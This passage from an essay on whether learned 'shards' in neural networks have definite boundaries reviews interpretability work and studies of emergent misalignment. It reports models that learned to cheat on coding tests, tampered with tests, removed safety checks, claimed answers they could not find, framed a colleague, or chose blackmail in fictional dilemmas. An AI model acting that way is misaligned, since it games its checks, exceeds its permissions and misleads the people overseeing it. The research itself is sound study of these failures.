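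*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident. The study also found that two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero or giving it a value from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. A claim about which neurons matter therefore has to specify how the experimenter disabled them.

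### When two observers can translate

If different methods find different units, observers may still be able to translate between them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when this must be possible. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about some parts of the world, X₁ to Xₙ. Each explains the connections between the parts with hidden variables, called latents, but Alice's latents may be quite different from Bob's.

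A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, says that the parts are independent once we know the latent:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, says that we can recover the latent from any one part:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain when we know part i, and ε is a small permitted error. A looser condition requires only that we can recover the latent from the rest when any one part is left out:

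H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

X₋ᵢ means all the parts except part i. When there are only two parts, the strict and loose conditions are the same.

A coin with an unknown bias shows how the loose and strict conditions differ. Once we know the bias, earlier flips don't help us predict later ones, so the bias meets the first condition. If 700 of 1,000 flips are heads, leaving out any one flip changes the estimated bias by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the bias also meets the loose condition, at least roughly. It fails the strict one because we can learn very little about the bias from a single flip. But if we treat the first 1,000 flips as one part and the next 1,000 as the other, we can estimate the bias from either part to within about three percentage points.

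By the main theorem, Alice can be sure of translating her latent into Bob's terms if and only if hers is natural. More exactly, her latent is then a function of any latent Bob uses that also makes the parts independent. Bob might think about where the coin's centre of mass is and never about its bias, but he will still have the information in Alice's latent. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either the first or the second batch of flips as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each.

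The result allows for some error. Wentworth and Lorell give an example where the observer wants to know only which side came up more often in one batch of 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing the other batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows a latent that makes the batches independent has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for someone who has to guess.

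The guarantee is weaker than a realist about shards would want. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, the theorem guarantees only that each can work out the other's. Alice might store the information as one number and Bob as two, and they would still disagree about how many units there are. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists or that the translation is easy to find. It also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the parts, so it can't be used to decide where the boundaries between those parts should go.

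### Could the family shard be natural?

Neither condition is about aims, so a shard can meet both even if its subshards steer towards different futures. For example, the parts could be Ruth's eight family habits, and the latent could be the core they share, which is that they apply only to relatives. Alice and Bob have never met Ruth and learn about her habits one by one.

The core fails the strict condition. Someone who learns only that Ruth phones her brother on his birthday can't tell whether she has a soft spot for relatives, men, or people she grew up with. The core probably meets the loose condition, because any seven of the habits would make it fairly clear that they are about relatives. An aim that only five of the habits serve would also fail the strict condition, since the other three give no evidence of it.

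The first condition could fail as well. Suppose Ruth also sends her grandmother birthday flowers. Even someone who knows that both habits concern relatives can learn from one that Ruth remembers birthdays, and so expect the other. Adding "remembers birthdays" to the latent would fix this, but make the latent even harder to recover from how Ruth tidies her flat.

The loose condition also lets in parts that don't belong. If Ruth's habit of watering the plants were added as a ninth part, both conditions would still hold, although the habit has nothing to do with the family. It is independent of the other parts, and the core can still be recovered when any one part is left out. Dividing the habits into two groups, as with the coin flips, doesn't help, because the conditions hold whichever group includes watering the plants. The strict condition would exclude this habit, but it would also exclude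 the phone call.

Natural latents could therefore help two observers agree that Ruth treats relatives differently, but the observers would still need something like the earlier comparison of bits to agree on which habits belong to the family shard. In a network, they would also have to agree on the subshards before applying either condition, which brings back the regress about boundaries.

### No privileged units, or poor tools

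The instability of features might mean that networks have no privileged units, or only that autoencoders are bad at finding them.

Several results suggest that the cause lies in the tools. The penalty on active features can create combinations such as the blue square. Training may also end too early for many autoencoders. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes autoencoders trained on a small arithmetic network. Their accuracy levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that an autoencoder trained with limited computing power can seem fully trained even though its features match another run's hardly better than random directions would.

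More training makes features more stable only up to a point. About 8% of features were still unstable after Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but rebuilt the activations less accurately. When they pooled stable features from many runs, the resulting dictionaries were stable and nearly as accurate as usual, which suggests some of the instability was avoidable.

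It may also be a mistake to look for units in activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decompose weights, note that this can work only if networks are modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) narrows the task to finding the components that process a chosen set of data. Someone interested in biscuits would then not have to decompose the whole agent, but the choice of data would be another that depends on interests.

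The exhaustive search for XOR circuits is the best evidence against realism. It checked every circuit it enumerated, so a better search would not reduce the 85 to one. A realist has to argue for stricter standards and show that these leave a single answer in networks of a realistic size, which nobody has done.

Instability doesn't prove that there are no true units, because the autoencoders could not reliably find the 20 definite features in the artificial data. Stability doesn't prove that a unit is privileged either, because 96 runs with the same penalty could all learn the same unnecessary combination. These runs differed only in their random numbers, whereas Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks had to suit inquirers with different aims.

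Stability at least rules out some illusions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random, a check they name after the dead salmon. Automatic labelling could still give many of the features plausible descriptions, but very few features reappeared with a different seed. A proposed shard that sounds convincing should have to pass a similar check.

### From representations to rewards

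Most of these results concern units of representation in general. GPT-2 learned about Einstein by predicting text, and the XOR networks learned from correct answers. A shard has to influence decisions and trace back to similar past rewards, and nothing suggests that the Einstein feature does either. Influences created by reward could have clearer or vaguer boundaries than features do. The results are a reason for caution about Drori's plan to use autoencoders on training updates, but they don't show that it would fail.

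Studies of how features change during reinforcement learning bear more directly on whether units split. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained separate feature-finding networks for successive stages of training. The most important features overlapped very little from one stage to the next under reinforcement learning, but a great deal when the model learned to imitate given answers. This difference does not establish that reward keeps breaking up old units and making new ones.

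But retraining the autoencoder can change the features by itself. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides a way to measure this by retraining the autoencoder as usual, but on activations from an unchanged model, so that any change in the features must come from retraining. Without this control, the low overlap under reinforcement learning is hard to interpret, especially if reward changes the model so little that random differences between the autoencoders affect the overlap more. The high overlap under imitation shows only that retraining doesn't always change the features much.

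Another solution is to keep the dictionary fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) did this for a model that learned from examples, using an autoencoder trained on the original model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed dictionary to track a language model with 1.5 billion weights as it learned from reward to solve maths problems. They trained one autoencoder on activations from every stage of training so that it could also include features that emerged late.

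Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that became more active were mainly for layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, and for arithmetic symbols. Before training, 5% of the model's answers were both correct and in the required format. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activations raised this to 19%, about the same as the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. Adding random directions did not have this effect. The share of correct answers, in any format, changed much less.

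About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly over a much longer run. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features made the model much worse at maths, but adding them to the original model produced only a small part of the improvement.

Someone who counts shards by past rewards might say the model acquired one, since all the changes came from training on maths problems. Someone who wants to control the model has good reason to treat layout and reasoning as separate shards, because the two developed at different speeds and responded differently to interference. Treating each of the ten features as a shard would give too many for either purpose, and a different seed might not have produced the same ten.

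## Language models in which learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

Rewarding Du and colleagues' model for maths gave it tidier layout and better maths, as one would expect. Reward can also change what a model does in situations very unlike its training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks (reward hacking), and then misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is usually called emergent misalignment. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread, even though cheating still earned reward.

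The number of shards involved is unclear, because one kind of reward influenced a wide range of behaviour and a change of wording narrowed that range. Such a model might have a single cheating shard, a broader trait such as disregard for rules, or both. The researchers generally write about personas, features and values, not shards, so describing their results in terms of shards is an interpretation.

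### Repeating the experiment with open models

Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models (two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS). The models wrote programs to solve competition problems and earned reward mainly for passing the tests. The researchers left three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem.

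The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. Either the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, or the model was first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. All four models learned to cheat in most runs when given the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did when trained on the documents alone.

Golechha and colleagues then gave the models the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, with stricter marking. The worst runs in the first setting misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases, averaged over the tests. The Olmo models that had learned from documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this misbehaviour came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The run with the 12.8% average did so 65% of the time, but scored 5.5% or less on every other test.

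We can count bits to see which description suits that run best. Suppose each test consisted of 200 answers.

| Description of the model | Bits to record which of the 1,200 answers were bad |
|---|---|
| Misbehaves 12.8% of the time on every test | 663 |
| Misbehaves 65% of the time on the framing test and 2.4% on the rest | 350 |
| Has a separate rate for each of the six tests | 330 |

Stating a percentage takes about 7 bits, and picking out one test takes about 3. The second description is clearly worth these 10 extra bits, but the third uses about 28 more bits, for four more percentages, to save only 20. A bad character that shows equally everywhere is therefore a poor description of this model. The model has a strong tendency to behave badly in one sort of situation and a slight tendency elsewhere.

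The framing belongs to a shard only if reward produced it, which is harder to establish. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the loopholes closed. The smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so it isn't clear how much of its high misalignment score came from cheating. The increase was clearer for the larger Olmo model. The invented documents also raised the scores of two models before they received any reward, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's study. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell.

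Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the worst run with a different random seed, the model framed its colleague 39% of the time instead of 65%.

### Three tricks or one habit

The model may have memorised the three loopholes separately, which Golechha and colleagues suspected was the simplest thing for it to learn. They also suspected that a greater variety of loopholes might have forced it to learn a general habit of looking for them, which would then have spread further.

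One of their readers found some support for memorisation by deleting all the reasoning a trained model had written before its answer and having it continue from there. The model still cheated in all 20 attempts. In the attempts the reader examined by hand, it could no longer solve the problem but carried out the cheat correctly. This cheating was closer to the baby's reflex of grabbing juice than to a plan.

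The number of habits may also change during training. In several long runs, the model learned to cheat, lost almost all its reward, and then learned to cheat again more reliably. Another reader suggested comparing the activations at the two stages to see whether separate tricks turned into a general habit at the second.

### Forbidden and permitted cheating

The prompt's wording may matter because it affects what the reward strengthens. If the prompt forbids cheating, the computations that lead to reward may include some that override an instruction, whereas a model that is allowed to cheat can earn the same reward while following instructions. The two reinforcement events would then be dissimilar even though the cheat and the reward are identical, and grouping events only by the rewarded behaviour would miss the difference.

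Golechha and colleagues couldn't clearly reproduce the effect that this explanation is meant to account for. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six prompts, ranging from forbidding cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and soonest when the prompt encouraged it. But on the two tests where the trained models misbehaved most, the rates of misbehaviour were highest with prompts meant to limit the spread. The rates were mostly low, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers had used a training setting that they later found might dampen the spread.

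Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. In a published discussion of its limits, Anthropic warns that it may be hard to choose an effective wording in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Anthropic also cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning reduced the cheating itself. The wording can evidently matter, but nobody can yet tell from the prompt how broad a shard will be.

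### Bad advice spreads differently from cheating

The kind of reward also affects what spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, or for writing insecure code. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In many of these experiments, the model began to give malicious or unethical answers. A version without safety training gave such answers considerably more often.

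They also trained a model from the same family on programming tasks, using a grader that didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time but gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. However, it became more likely to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated and became less deceptive about tools.

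| Carving | What it predicts in new situations | How well it does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tricks | The model cheats only where a trick it knows will work | Misses the deception about tools and the removal of safety checks |
| One cheating shard | The model cuts corners wherever it can seem to succeed | Fits the model that learned to cheat, but is too narrow for models rewarded for bad advice |
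| A bad character | The model is malicious in most situations | Fits many of the models rewarded for bad advice, but not the one that learned to cheat |

None of these ways of dividing up learned influences is best for every model, but two of them may be true of the same model. The evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, whereas shards in the strict sense are formed by reward, so it only concerns how learned influences divide. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly malicious, and then retrained it on harmless examples. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

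The health advice had removed most of the broad influence but left more of the narrow habit. We can't describe that result if we treat the two as a single unit. We would learn more about shards from the same experiment on a model that had learned from reward.

### A character that came before the reward

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study what fine-tuning on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Ten of these features influenced misbehaviour most strongly.

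The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the malice of fine-tuned models. Several others relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did produce errors. No single feature produced the same overall pattern of misbehaviour as the fine-tuned models showed.

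These features can become more active without a visible change in behaviour. When 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. Such answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat by imitation and gave no malicious answers to the same questions. Anyone who wants an early warning therefore has a reason to include the persona in a description of the model, even when a simple list of habits predicts its present behaviour just as well.

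The persona seems to predate the reward training. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many personas from ordinary text, and that later training strengthens a bad one because that persona makes the trained answers more likely. Reinforcement learning gives a model only one number per answer, far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

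Later studies support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a group of persona directions before any misalignment training and compares their effects with those of random directions, which makes it harder to dismiss the persona as a label researchers attached afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

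Comparing weights before and after training leads to a similar conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning had largely reused what the neurons already did. Narrow training still left readable traces, since the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into the models.

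If the persona comes from text, it isn't a shard, for the same reason that the baby's world model isn't part of the juice shard. Reward can add a tendency to draw on the persona in certain contexts. That tendency may take few bits to describe, just as Ruth's family shard took fewer bits once we assumed she already knew who her relatives were. It could also explain how rewarding one narrow behaviour has such wide effects, because a small change in when the model uses a character brings in everything the model has learned about how such characters behave.

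*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. To tell the two explanations apart, the paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as the original model did in each of many roles. If the model still became more villainous while its other characters stayed distinct, a shift towards one persona would be enough to explain the spread. If it did not become more villainous, that would favour the rival explanation, and looking for a single trait behind the misbehaviour would be misleading.

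### Whether good behaviour spreads

Developers would like good habits to spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a problem they had found in Claude 4, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning or training on documents.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant declining to do the harmful thing in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These worked as well as the larger set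 with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

Grouping the training examples by the reasons they contain predicts these results better than grouping them by how the situations look. Grouping by looks wrongly predicts that the near-copies of the test would help most. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects, so the point may well hold for reward too.

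Claude's good behaviour also depended on context. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests also carried over slightly better to the dilemmas when the researchers varied the instructions and listed tools the model didn't need. But they don't believe any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward.

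Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model behaved much the same in realistic tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs did worsen its behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

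Rewarding good behaviour directly also has different effects in different models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, following an earlier OpenAI study. One open model improved on subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, but the effects in other models were much weaker. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better training data.

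In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them the same alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, so nobody could have predicted those values from the fine-tuning alone. If reward works the same way, a list of past rewards won't be enough to predict how broadly a shard affects behaviour.

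### What each side can conclude

A realist can find some support in the persona, which exists before the harmful training. Earlier work cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction as they become misaligned. A unit that appears this reliably is a better candidate for a natural kind than most autoencoder features. But the persona is a kind of character that models learn from text, and the realist needs kinds of influence that reward creates. The influence of rewarded cheating varied with the model and the random seed, and perhaps with a sentence in the prompt. A realist could say that each run produced its own shard with a definite boundary, but would still have to locate one of those boundaries.

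A defender of real patterns can keep both the cheating shard and the broader trait, using the shard to predict what a model will do on coding tasks and the trait to predict what it will do elsewhere. But the defender could then explain any result in hindsight, citing the shard if the misbehaviour stayed narrow and the trait if it spread. To avoid this, the defender should say in advance how far a new model's misbehaviour will spread, based on the rewards, the prompt and the activity of the persona features.

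Ward and colleagues' method of confining learned cheating to a removable set of units would allow a stricter test. Researchers could use it to train a model to cheat, confirm that the model also frames colleagues, and then delete the units. An engineer who wanted to remove both behaviours could treat them as one shard if the framing stopped along with the cheating, but would have to deal with the framing separately if it continued.
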